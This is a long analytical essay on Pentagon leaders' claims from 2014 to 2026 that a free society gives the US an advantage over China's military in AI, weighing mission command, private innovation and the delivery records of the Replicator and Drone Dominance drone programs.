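# Pentagon leaders' claims that democratic innovation culture wins in military AI

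## What Pentagon leaders have claimed, from Robert Work to Pete Hegseth

Since 2014, senior officials at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) have argued that a free society gives American forces an edge in military artificial intelligence over China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Most of the claims come from three officials: Robert Work, deputy secretary from 2014 to 2017; Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary from 2021 to 2025; and Pete Hegseth, who became secretary in January 2025. The secretary is the department's civilian head, and the deputy secretary handles much of its daily management. In May 2023, Hicks called China the "pacing military challenge" (Department of Defense, 2023), meaning the competitor whose progress determines how fast the Pentagon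 has to move.

The argument uses three military terms. Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. For example, a captain ordered to hold a bridge until noon so that another unit can cross chooses her own positions. A battle network is the set of linked sensors, command posts and weapons that a force uses to find and strike targets. AI matters to both because software that sifts the sensor data can give a better picture of the battle to that captain, or to a general who would rather decide everything himself. A weapon is attritable if it is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it in combat, as some small drones are.

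### Work's bet on people

Work made the original claim as part of the Third Offset, the Pentagon effort of 2014 to 2018 to restore a US military edge through AI, autonomy and new ways of organizing. An offset strategy tries to counter an opponent's strength without matching the size of its forces. The United States had relied on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and on precision-guided conventional weapons from the 1970s, to make up for a larger Soviet army. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) recounts that by 2014 defense planners believed China and Russia had used the years of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars to catch up, and had built long-range missiles and air defenses that would make it hard for American forces even to reach a war in Asia or Europe. Work also faced the problem that most new technology now came from commercial firms,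 above all in Silicon Valley, that had little interest in selling to the military.

On 14 December 2015, Work presented the case at a forum at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The plan centered on human-machine teaming, which means dividing a task between people and machines so that they do better together than either would alone. Work's example was a battle network that learns during the fight. In it, seven missiles fly at a group of warships, and one climbs to observe how the ships defend themselves. It reports anything unfamiliar to a learning system, which proposes a change, and a human mission commander uses the proposal to adjust the next salvo of seven.

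In the speech, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he made a claim that later officials have restated: "The advantage we have as we start this competition is our people." He said tech-savvy people "who've grown up in a democracy, in the iWorld", would "kick the crap out of" people who had grown up with the same gadgets under an authoritarian regime. His reason, offered as a hypothesis, was that authoritarian regimes distrust their own soldiers and will prefer full automation.

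The rest of the speech is much more cautious than that sentence, which out of context sounds like a prediction of victory. "We shouldn't count on a lasting advantage," Work told the audience. Companies, not governments, were driving AI, Work said, so its advances would "be available to everybody". American planners in the 1970s had known that the Soviet Union could not follow them into advanced information technology, but nobody could assume the same about China. Work compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when every major army could buy radios, aircraft and tanks, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best.

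In the question period, the journalist Sydney Freedberg pressed Work on whether American military institutions or culture had anything that China or Russia could not duplicate the way they duplicated technology. Work said the United States had "a marked advantage as we start", but he was "not willing to say" that it would keep "an enduring advantage in human capital" over the whole competition. If rivals began to empower their junior leaders, let them make mistakes and did it better than the Americans, he said, "that's going to be a problem".

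Work's evidence for the head start was thin. To show how American service members solve problems, he told a story about early Cold War submarine crews who, bored on 90-day patrols, built a machine that measured the electrical resistance of candies to find the ones with peanut butter inside. The story included no comparison with sailors from other countries.

### The 2018 strategy

The Pentagon adopted its first AI strategy in 2018, after Work had left, and published a summary in February 2019. In a passage close to Work's argument, the *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists "the innovative character of our forces" among the military's greatest strengths. Officials expected the most important uses of AI to come from experiments at the "forward edge", far from headquarters and laboratories, where the people who use a tool discover what it is good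 for. Central offices would supply the shared data, reusable software, common standards and cloud computing that a unit cannot easily build for itself, and a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would run these shared resources.

The strategy also depended on commercial partners. Officials wrote that American companies and universities were "at the forefront of modern AI advances", and they promised to lower the barriers that kept start-ups away from defense work. Their model was the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military. It had signed nearly 100 prototype contracts since 2016, typically in under 90 days. The department said that "several" of the prototypes had then moved on to the armed services. People in the defense business call this gap between prototyping and adoption the valley of death, where prototypes that work still fail because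 nobody funds their production.

The department did not state anywhere in the summary that democracies win. The tone is closer to alarm. Officials wrote that Chinese and Russian spending on military AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages", and that failing to adopt AI would leave the Pentagon with weapons irrelevant to the country's defense. They presented even the department's culture as a work in progress, saying that it was "building a culture" that rewards risk-taking and quick, small failures, and that this would not be easy.

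### "Never blunt, steal, or copy"

Hicks claimed a permanent advantage, whereas Work had promised one only at the start of a competition. At the Defense News Conference in Arlington, Virginia, in early September 2023, she said that China had spent 20 years building a military to blunt American advantages. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she said that American ingenuity was one advantage China could "never blunt, steal, or copy", "because it's embedded in our people".

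Hicks also used the speech to promote Replicator, the plan she had announced days before to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within two years. Its purpose complicates the boast a little, since she was relying on ingenuity and large numbers of cheap machines to make up for China having more ships, missiles and forces.

Two months later, the same ideas entered official strategy. On 2 November 2023 the Pentagon replaced its 2018 strategy with a new plan from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as its central AI office in 2022. Craig Martell, who ran the CDAO, summed up the approach as "speed, agility, responsibility and learning" in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption of new technologies* (2023). Developers would work as software companies do,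 giving users an early version, watching what went wrong, fixing it, and releasing the next version within hours or days instead of months. The same process was supposed to provide the responsibility, on the theory that constant testing by real users makes a system safer and gives people grounds to trust it.

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), with a foreword by Hicks, is the fullest official statement of the democratic case. Hicks wrote that the United States would succeed through its strengths and would not outpace its adversaries by imitating them. She listed "our democratic values, our diverse and open society" first among those strengths, before ingenuity, the innovation base and allies. Later in the document, officials wrote that the department uses these strengths by "distributing authority" and letting leaders "innovate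 at the edge". They also repeated the 2022 National Defense Strategy's claim that competitors "cannot match" these strengths.

In the same plan, officials conceded that the Pentagon's computer systems remained an obstacle to hiring people from the best private firms. They also made an exception to the preference for local initiative by saying the department would try to centralize some AI development platforms, because so few people knew how to adapt AI systems safely and reliably.

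In January 2024 Hicks made the argument to investors at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington. "Our starting position is stronger as a free and open society," she said, adding that the Pentagon did not try to make innovation "toe the party line", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Makes Case That Effective Defense Innovation Is Moving Forward* (2024). She also repeated the line about an advantage that China could not steal or copy, which is a more sweeping claim, because a starting position can be lost. In March she credited the American lead to a free society's values but added that the lead was "never guaranteed", as Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024) reported.

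### Hegseth's list of advantages

Under the Trump administration, officials began to talk more about companies and chips. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, explained the American lead to a panel in California in December 2025 by saying that the four leading AI companies and the most advanced chips were all American. He also worried about Chinese advantages that fit poorly with the idea that free societies win. He said China's leaders can "dictate top down" when they make something a national priority, can combine their data faster, and have more people to put on the research. He said his own department was "vastly under utilizing AI" compared with the general public, according to the transcript of the Reagan National Defense Forum's *Deterrence by Design* (2025).

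Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, a six-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. In it the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to invest in what Hegseth called America's "core asymmetric advantages". There are five:

- computing power for AI
- innovation in AI models
- entrepreneurial dynamism
- capital markets
- operational data from two decades of combat and intelligence work, which "no other military can replicate"

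In a section of the memo headed "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth argued that small teams competing on open measures of success had made American companies the leaders in AI, and that the military should copy them. Another order requires the newest commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release.

Language about democracy or free societies has disappeared from the memo entirely. The nearest thing to it is a project for "democratizing" AI experimentation, which means giving three million employees access to chatbots and similar tools. The word "free" occurs once, in a demand for models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. China is missing by name as well, and Hegseth wrote only of adversaries, though GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* described the memo as partly a response to China's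 military buildup. (There is also a classified annex, which may be more specific.)

Hegseth kept the idea of delegation but applied it to managing agencies. "Mission command governs this ecosystem," he wrote in a companion memo of the same date, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). Mission command is a term for how officers lead soldiers in battle, but Hegseth used it to describe how a secretary manages a group of Pentagon offices. These offices, which include DIU and the CDAO, now answer to Michael as the department's single chief technology officer. Hegseth was also more realistic than Hicks had been about copying. He assumed that adversaries would copy American products, and wrote that the Pentagon's job is to "adopt them faster than our adversaries can copy them".

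Three days later, the free-society language returned in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Speaking at the company's Texas rocket factory, Hegseth said that "America's open scientific community is an advantage authoritarian regimes cannot replicate". He argued that rivals could read American papers, copy inventions and train their own models on the output of American ones, but could not reproduce a culture of open research. "They do not have our entrepreneurs," he said. He praised an Army captain who had emailed him a plan for using AI in his unit, as proof that good ideas come from the bottom up. He added, in a condition Work might have recognized, that none of these advantages would matter if the Pentagon's bureaucracy suffocated them.

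So within one week the secretary left democracy out of his orders to the department but included it in a speech to a technology company. The difference in audience probably explains much of this. Many of these speeches were meant to recruit investors and companies. Hicks reminded investors in January 2024 that the Pentagon was asking for $145 billion for research and development and $170 billion for procurement. Hegseth thanked Google and Elon Musk's xAI for supplying their models, and promised start-ups quicker answers. Beijing was also an audience. Work described a policy of "reveal to deter", under which the Pentagon shows some capabilities so that an opponent will doubt its chances and wonder what else there is. These motives don't make the claims false, but a speaker who wants to attract capital or discourage an attack has little reason to dwell on doubts, so the concessions that Work,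 Hicks and Michael made anyway deserve extra weight.

### Three arguments under one slogan

"Democracies will win at military AI" bundles together three arguments, and each could be right while the others are wrong.

1. **Delegation.** American forces trust junior people to act on their own initiative. AI rewards that habit, and the PLA cannot easily acquire it.
2. **Private innovation.** Competing American companies produce better technology than state-directed ones, and the Pentagon can get it into the hands of troops. China has to manage with military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military work.
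3. **Values.** Democratic values lead to responsible AI, which until 2026 meant the Pentagon's rules and practices for lawful, tested and accountable use. Systems built that way work better and earn more trust from operators and allies.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. For example, a successful year for American AI laboratories does not establish whether a sergeant may act on the software's output.

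All three also come in a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that the United States has a head start, which is what Work meant by "as we start", and a fair comparison of the two militaries today could confirm it. The strong version is that the United States is sure to win, as in "never blunt, steal, or copy". Supporting that would require showing that China cannot change, or cannot change without ceasing to be authoritarian, and the speeches contain at most a sketch of such a proof.

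Claims about culture also need to be separated from claims about money, chips and data. Work's 2015 claim was about how people grow up. Of the five advantages in Hegseth's memo, only entrepreneurial dynamism is plainly cultural, and model innovation is perhaps half cultural. The other three are assets that an autocracy could also have. One that had fought for twenty years would have combat data, and one with enough advanced chips could train large models whatever its military culture. Free societies may be better at producing deep capital markets and good chip designers, which would make culture an indirect cause of these advantages, but an American lead in computing power is not enough to show that.

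## Mission command and trust: would American soldiers make better use of AI?

Work argued for delegation again on 28 October 2016, alongside General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They were on a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The program in CSIS's *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy* (2016) lists Kathleen Hicks as moderator. She gave her own speeches on the subject seven years later.

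Work said that "we expect the network to disassemble" in a war, and that the Pentagon relied on people under mission command to keep operating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Democracy's Tactical Advantage*. Selva then contrasted two uses of datalinks, which carry data between ships, aircraft and ground units. Western forces generally use them to let each unit see what the others see. In "a country that shall not be named", leaders who believe they have the best view of the battle use similar links to send each unit its orders. If an enemy cuts the links, Selva said, the Western network "degrades gracefully", while the other side's forces "don't know what to do". He didn't name the country, so nobody can check the contrast against a particular army.

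Put together with Work's 2015 speech, this makes an argument with five premises:

1. In a war between major powers, each side will break the other's battle network.
2. American units can keep fighting without orders.
3. Growing up in a democracy builds the initiative this takes.
4. Authoritarian leaders distrust their own people, so they centralize command or automate it fully.
5. People teamed with machines beat machines alone.

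The premise about democracy is the reason to expect the American advantage to last. If an army can train recruits from any society to take initiative, then the advantage comes from a training program that a rival can copy.

### How much is delegation worth?

There is good evidence that networks will break. In 2015 Work said Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that when they used a radio while fighting Russian units, concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes, and that jamming brought down their drones. A little over a year later, in Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), he said that Russia and China had spent heavily on cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons to disable American networks. This is a problem for his own program, because missiles that learn from one another in flight also need working links. He admitted in 2015 that there was "a lot of skepticism"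 inside the department about protecting such a network.

The value of delegation depends on how likely a force is to lose its link to headquarters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a centralized force succeeds in 90% of its missions while the link works, because headquarters coordinates everything, but in only 20% once the enemy cuts it. A delegating force coordinates a little less well, so it succeeds in 80% of missions with the link and 60% without it. If the chance of losing the link is 40%, the centralized force succeeds in 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62% of missions, and the delegating force in 72%.

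Now suppose the centralized force gets weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, raising its success rate without the link from 20% to 50%.

| Chance of losing the link | Delegating force | Centralized force | Centralized force with onboard autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 83% | 86% |
| 20% | 76% | 76% | 82% |
| 40% | 72% | 62% | 74% |
| 50% | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 66% |

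Delegating decisions to subordinates works better than central control once the chance of losing the communications link exceeds 20%. If the centralized force has the autonomous weapons, that threshold rises to 50%. Machine autonomy can substitute for trusted subordinates, because a drone that picks its own route and target doesn't need a lieutenant to pick them.

The two panelists' predictions are therefore in tension. Selva expected the authoritarian force to freeze when its links fail, while Work expected authoritarian regimes to automate. The more they automate, the less the United States gains from the weakness Selva described. American forces can buy autonomy too. If it raised the delegating force's success rate without the link from 60% to 70%, the threshold would fall back to about 33%. But much of the contest would then depend on who builds better autonomous weapons, and where the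 soldiers grew up would matter less.

Greg Grant, who helped Work develop the Third Offset, seems to agree that people are not enough. In Manea's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025), he pointed out that China could mass its forces near Taiwan while the United States would have to move its own across the Pacific. He argued that an outnumbered force needs a technological edge and that "fighting spirit" is an unreliable basis for a strategy.

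### Does democracy teach initiative?

The best academic support for Work's claim comes from *Democracies at War*, by the political scientists Reiter and Stam. They found that democracies win about 80% of the wars they fight, and gave two reasons. Elected leaders fear how voters would react to a defeat, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Soldiers from societies that emphasize individuality also fight with more initiative and better leadership. Only the second reason supports Work, because caution about starting wars would not help in a war that Beijing started.

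In *Democracy and Battlefield Military Effectiveness*, Reiter and Stam (1998) used a database of major battles from 1800 to 1982 and found that democratic armies showed substantially better initiative, superior leadership and marginally better logistics. All three advantages dwindled as wars lengthened, so the United States may not be able to count on them in a long war with China.

In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), Biddle and Long reanalyzed a corrected version of the same data. In 1984, reviewers had checked 159 entries from eight battles and judged 67% of them wrong, and the Army later revised the database twice. The new version covered 381 battles since 1900, 223 of which had records complete enough to use. Biddle and Long measured performance by the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, so a lower ratio is better for the attacker.

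They first tested regime type alongside numbers of troops and weapons. More democratic attackers did better, as Reiter and Stam would expect, but this model explained only 4% of the variation in losses. They then added years of schooling, culture and recent coups (a sign of trouble between a government and its army). The new model explained 42% of the variation, and the effect of democracy reversed. When those other traits were equal, more democratic attackers suffered more casualties for each one they inflicted.

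That reversal is fragile too. Biddle and Long used a country's main religion as a rough stand-in for its culture, and their two strongest cultural results came from a handful of wars, fought by the United States against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951 and by Israel against Arab opponents between 1948 and 1982. When they dropped culture from the model, democracy had no significant effect in either direction. They left the thesis "unresolved" because the answer depends on what causes what. If democracy produces educated recruits and calm relations with the army, it helps indirectly. If wealth and calm relations produce democracy, as Desch (2002) argued in *Democracy and Victory*, democracy deserves little of the credit.

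Neither team measured how a unit behaves after it loses contact with headquarters, which is what Selva was talking about. Their averages are also weak evidence about contemporary China, which Biddle and Long named among the autocracies that have at least one of the traits that do seem to help.

German military history also offers a counterexample. Breaking Defense, reporting on Work's 2015 speech, pointed out that Imperial Germany invented the tactics in which small teams of stormtroopers, acting on their own initiative, slipped through gaps in rigid French and British lines. Nazi Germany, a dictatorship, then added tanks, radios and aircraft and used these tactics to beat democratic France. In the question period, Work himself used blitzkrieg as his example of technology making soldiers more effective, and said that the Germans had to train people in "this mission command".

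The German case suggests that training matters a great deal, so growing up in America would not by itself be enough to prepare soldiers for mission command. *Officer and Enlisted Quality Comparison in the US and PLA*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, supports the same conclusion. It describes mission command as a skill that subordinates learn by using it constantly in garrison, and says that units without this practice fail quickly when communications break down in combat.

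### The PLA's complaints about its own officers

Work and Selva's claims are better supported for the PLA as it is now, and the best evidence comes from the PLA itself. Its leaders have a slogan, the "Five Incapables", for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, counted 163 articles in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, that used this slogan after it appeared in 2015. Commanders designed 17 large exercises in 2016 to work on the problem. Blasko, a retired US Army officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, doubts that this self-criticism is meant to make foreigners complacent, since nearly all of it is in Chinese and the troops have to study it.

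The Pentagon agrees with the diagnosis. Its 2023 report on China's military repeated the slogan and noted concerns that poor training and education had left some commanders unprepared for modern war, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In a chapter of Frohman and Rausch's *The PLA in a Complex Security Environment* (2025), Blasko and Rick Gunnell of the US Army War College found that the PLA was still identifying significant weaknesses in combat leadership and political loyalty, even after its big reorganization of 2015 to 2020.

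These complaints need careful reading because they concern "some" officers, they are meant to push units to train harder, and nobody has made a comparable count of American self-criticism. They also count against part of Work's argument. Mission command requires officers to grasp a superior's intention, make decisions, and cope with surprises. A leadership that has spent years criticizing its officers for lacking these skills doesn't seem to want soldiers who only follow orders.

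The PLA does want initiative, but under party supervision. From the company level up, a commander and a political officer share responsibility for everything the unit does. The PLA calls this dual leadership a "magic weapon", and Blasko and Gunnell describe it as a way to make sure that everyone understands the mission. The rules let a commander in combat decide alone when time is short, according to *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders*, another Air University study, but the unit's party committee still shares responsibility for the decision and is likely to review it afterward.

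A captain who expects that review has a reason to play safe. A formal model in *Rulers and Generals* shows how the same fear could affect senior commanders when a ruler judges them by the results of their battles. Generals who expect severe punishment if they lose their commands may ignore what they can see of the battlefield when deciding whether to attack. The model ties this problem to autocracy, where rulers have to worry about coups. This explanation is more convincing than Work's remarks about growing up in the "iWorld", because the incentives would persist however well the PLA educated its officers.

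AI could help the PLA with the problems caused by its inexperience. Blasko and Gunnell report that the PLA is applying AI to open-source intelligence about foreign militaries and making more use of simulators and virtual reality, especially to train pilots and staff officers. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has an unusually strong reason to want realistic practice. But this training might not make officers more willing to use their own judgment.

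Work had already conceded that a rival who empowered its junior leaders better than the Americans would be a problem. But he also said that giving the rival's soldiers more initiative would "inevitably" bring more meritocracy and "a more democratic approach inside their armed forces", which might help the United States in the long run. He gave no evidence for this, and the German army is again a counterexample, because it delegated more than its enemies did and still served a dictatorship until the end.

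### Would China take people out of the loop?

Work drew his evidence that authoritarian regimes automate from the Soviet Union and Russia. He said the Soviet Union had conceived its version of a battle network as completely automated, and he quoted the chief of the Russian general staff, Valery Gerasimov, on the prospect of fully robotic units. He said of China only that it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. By 2017 he had softened the prediction, telling Eliason that an authoritarian regime "might" see people with the authority to decide as an impediment and prefer algorithms.

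In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, described Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human thought, which would push commanders toward automation. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defense experts worried about whether they could trust AI systems in war at all. Distrust of soldiers also doesn't have to lead to autonomous weapons. A party that insists on absolute control of its army has reason to be nervous about machines that act alone, just as it is about soldiers who do. It might prefer AI that helps headquarters see more and issue better orders, much like the kind of network Selva described.

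China's declared policy is that people stay in charge of AI. Its account of talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in September 2026 used the phrase "always under human control" (Stan, *Always under human control*, 2026). Xi again called for human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

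It is unclear how much this restrains anyone. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent's fuller wording, which was that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". That could leave many smaller actions unrestricted, such as a drone attacking a single truck. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

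So Beijing's stated position contradicts Work's prediction, but outsiders can see little of what China does in practice. Better evidence would be how a Chinese drone behaves when it loses its link, which a summit statement can't establish. American policy also has exceptions. Work told Eliason that machines might have to make the decisions in cyber defense, electronic warfare and probably missile defense, where attacks come too fast for people to react. He wanted humans to make every decision about offensive lethal force, but added that in 30 years somebody would need to "check in and see how this goes". The two countries' stated policies are closer than his 2015 hypothesis implied.

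### Chess, twenty years later

If China did automate fully, Work's argument would still hold only if people and machines together could beat machines alone. His evidence was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers defeated grandmasters and chess programs. The example was already ten years old when he used it, and it is weaker evidence now because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult a program for days before each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

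Chess is a poor model of war because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI alone was better, partly because people are bad at knowing when to defer to it. The experiments used civilian tasks, with no enemy supplying false data.

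So in a battle network, teaming soldiers with AI will help in some jobs and hurt in others. A soldier can improve on the software by recognizing that the "tank" on the screen is a plywood decoy, but an operator who keeps overruling a missile-defense system that is usually right worsens its performance. As the software improves, people help in fewer jobs, so an advantage built on teaming has to be rechecked constantly.

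### The general on the link

Selva's contrast is also weak because a datalink that shows every unit what the others see can show it to a general too. P. W. Singer, in *Tactical Generals* (2009), described a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone video, then ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. Commanders used to be less able to do this because no headquarters could follow hundreds of squads at once. AI that watches every feed and flags the interesting ones would loosen that limit, and American commanders might then centralize simply because they could, even if they trusted their soldiers.

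Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay gave the best reply to this worry in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argued that AI makes predictions easier to produce, but a decision also takes judgment about which outcomes matter and what risks are worth running. Good judgment therefore becomes more valuable as predictions become plentiful. Software might estimate that a building holds enemy troops, for example, but somebody still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the danger to the family next door.

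That is a good argument for keeping people in command, but it doesn't establish which people. A general could make all the important judgments at headquarters and leave the captain to carry them out. Work hoped for the opposite, and told Eliason about small "empowered teams" near the front that could call in fire from the whole NATO network. But in the same interview, he said one question the Pentagon still had to answer was what type of commander could best lead forces of people and machines.

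## Private-sector innovation and the test of Replicator

The argument from private innovation has three premises:

1. Free markets produce more innovation than state direction does.
2. The US military can turn that innovation into weapons in large numbers.
3. China cannot copy the result quickly.

In 2016, Work was still warning that commercial AI would reach everybody, which suggests that copying would not take long. If he was right, who invents something matters less than which military uses it first.

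If Chinese laboratories match a new American model after L months, the PLA then needs C months to get the matching model to its troops, and the Pentagon needs A months to get the American one to its own, American troops get AI of that quality first only if A is smaller than L + C. In a hypothetical case where China is 6 months behind, the PLA needs 12 months and the Pentagon needs 24, Chinese troops get it six months earlier, even though Americans invented it. If the Pentagon needs one month, as Hegseth ordered in January 2026, American troops get it 17 months earlier.

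Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, said that the department has "an innovation adoption problem" (quoted in Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, *Is Replicator Replicable?*, 2025). Replicator was meant to fix that problem, and it is the best public test of whether the department can, because Pentagon leaders announced a rough quantity and a deadline.

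### Thousands of drones in two years

When Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, she set a goal of "multiple thousands" of systems in several domains, such as air and sea, by August 2025. The main customer was the US command in the Pacific. Its leader, Admiral Samuel Paparo, has talked of filling the Taiwan Strait with enough drones to make it a "hellscape" for an invasion fleet.

*Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history that Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, published in June 2026, describes several valleys of death where others see one. A good idea can fail between basic research and development, between a prototype and an official program, or between a program and production in useful numbers. Replicator targeted the step from prototype to production. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service each confirm in turn that a weapon meets a need,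 which can take one to two years. Replicator's staff put all three on one secure call and chose the first group of systems in under four months. The services bought the systems, while DIU acted as the "engine room" that found and removed obstacles.

Hicks did not ask for a special fund because the normal budget cycle would have taken the whole two years. Her team estimated the cost at $500 million a year, or about $1 billion in total. They planned to take the first half from existing budgets, partly by moving money out of programs that were failing to spend it, and to request the second half in the next regular budget.

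In November 2024 the department said it had considered more than 500 companies. Over 30 had won awards for hardware or software, and three quarters of those were non-traditional defense contractors, many with their first Pentagon contract. The systems it named included the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb that can circle while its operator looks for a target, and reconnaissance drones from the newer firms Anduril and PDW. So Replicator did give start-ups access to Pentagon contracts, a large part of what Silicon Valley had been asking for.

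### Hundreds delivered

T.S. Allen, who directed the drone part of Replicator at DIU, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left in early summer 2025. There were "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*.

That is well short of multiple thousands, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. The Pentagon classifies the exact number, and Allen left about two months before the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) also put the total at "only hundreds", but the passage, as quoted in The Washington Times (2025), relies on "one former defense official", who may well be Allen again. Nobody has published a count for the end of August.

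Critics also complain about secrecy. The Congressional Research Service noted that some members of Congress had trouble getting information about Replicator, and that this could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analyzed the program's costs and capabilities. Hicks and Sherman answer that they deliberately hid details from the PLA, and that cleared members of Congress and companies could get classified briefings. Secrecy about designs and deployments is easy to defend, but it is harder to see what Beijing would have learned from a delivery total published after the deadline, since the goal had been public for two years.

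Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether the Pentagon met the goal. They also argue that Replicator "was never just about buying drones", and that its larger purpose was to show the department a faster way to buy anything. There is good evidence that they meant this from the start and didn't adopt it later to excuse a shortfall. The charter that Pentagon leaders agreed before the launch called for using each 18-month effort to find and fix "key systemic barriers". But they also believed that the Pentagon has a "show me" culture, in which a visible success wins over doubters. If that is right, the number of drones matters a great deal, because a shortfall would also weaken the case for the method.

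People who worked on Replicator disagree about what went wrong. Some told The Washington Times that DIU had favored newcomers whose products were still prototypes. One industry source said Silicon Valley was "very good at marketing" and that "deliverables have been lacking". A former official blamed the Trump administration for treating Replicator as a Biden project, and another said DIU had to buy drones itself when the services cut their purchases. In a second Washington Times article (2025), a former official defended start-ups, saying venture-backed firms can increase production quickly and big traditional contractors often cannot. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the contracts and delivery dates are secret.

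### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

In late 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that it had moved Replicator from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. It also denied that Replicator was the model for Hegseth's buying reforms, calling it one of many efforts that went around the existing system instead of fixing it. Hicks and Sherman prefer the testimony of Paparo, who said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it.

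The new group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). All but $1 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a process that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. By September the bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, also described a side effect of buying from many competing firms. One Special Forces unit was exercising with six to eight different drone systems, each requiring its own skills, and Marks wanted to pick one or two.

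The best public delivery figures come from a separate program, Drone Dominance, which DIU helps to run. Companies bring small attack drones to a contest called a Gauntlet, military operators fly them, and the highest scorers get orders. In June 2026 the Department of Defense said it had ordered 30,000 drones after the first contest. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that the program's website listed 22,320 drones on 25 August, of which companies had delivered 13,440, or 60%. The schedule had called for delivery of all of them within four and a half months, and more than five had passed. Only three of the eleven companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection.

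| Effort | Goal or order | Deliveries made public |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" by August 2025 | Hundreds by early summer 2025 |
| Drone Dominance, first contest | 22,320 within 4.5 months | 13,440 after more than 5 months |
| 2026 shipments to the Middle East command | No public target | 1,300+ attack drones, 100+ sea drones, 24,000+ counter-drone systems |

The last row needs some care. In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" to its Middle East command that year. Nearly all were counter-drone equipment, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

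Drone Dominance has still delivered far more drones in months than Replicator is known to have delivered in almost two years, though its drones are much simpler. The Army has talked of buying about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Replicator had the same budget for several thousand systems, so if it had bought 5,000, they would have averaged $200,000 each. All 11 drones that flew the long-distance test in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometers, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. A squad defending a beach could use these drones, but Paparo needs many weapons that fly or sail much farther.

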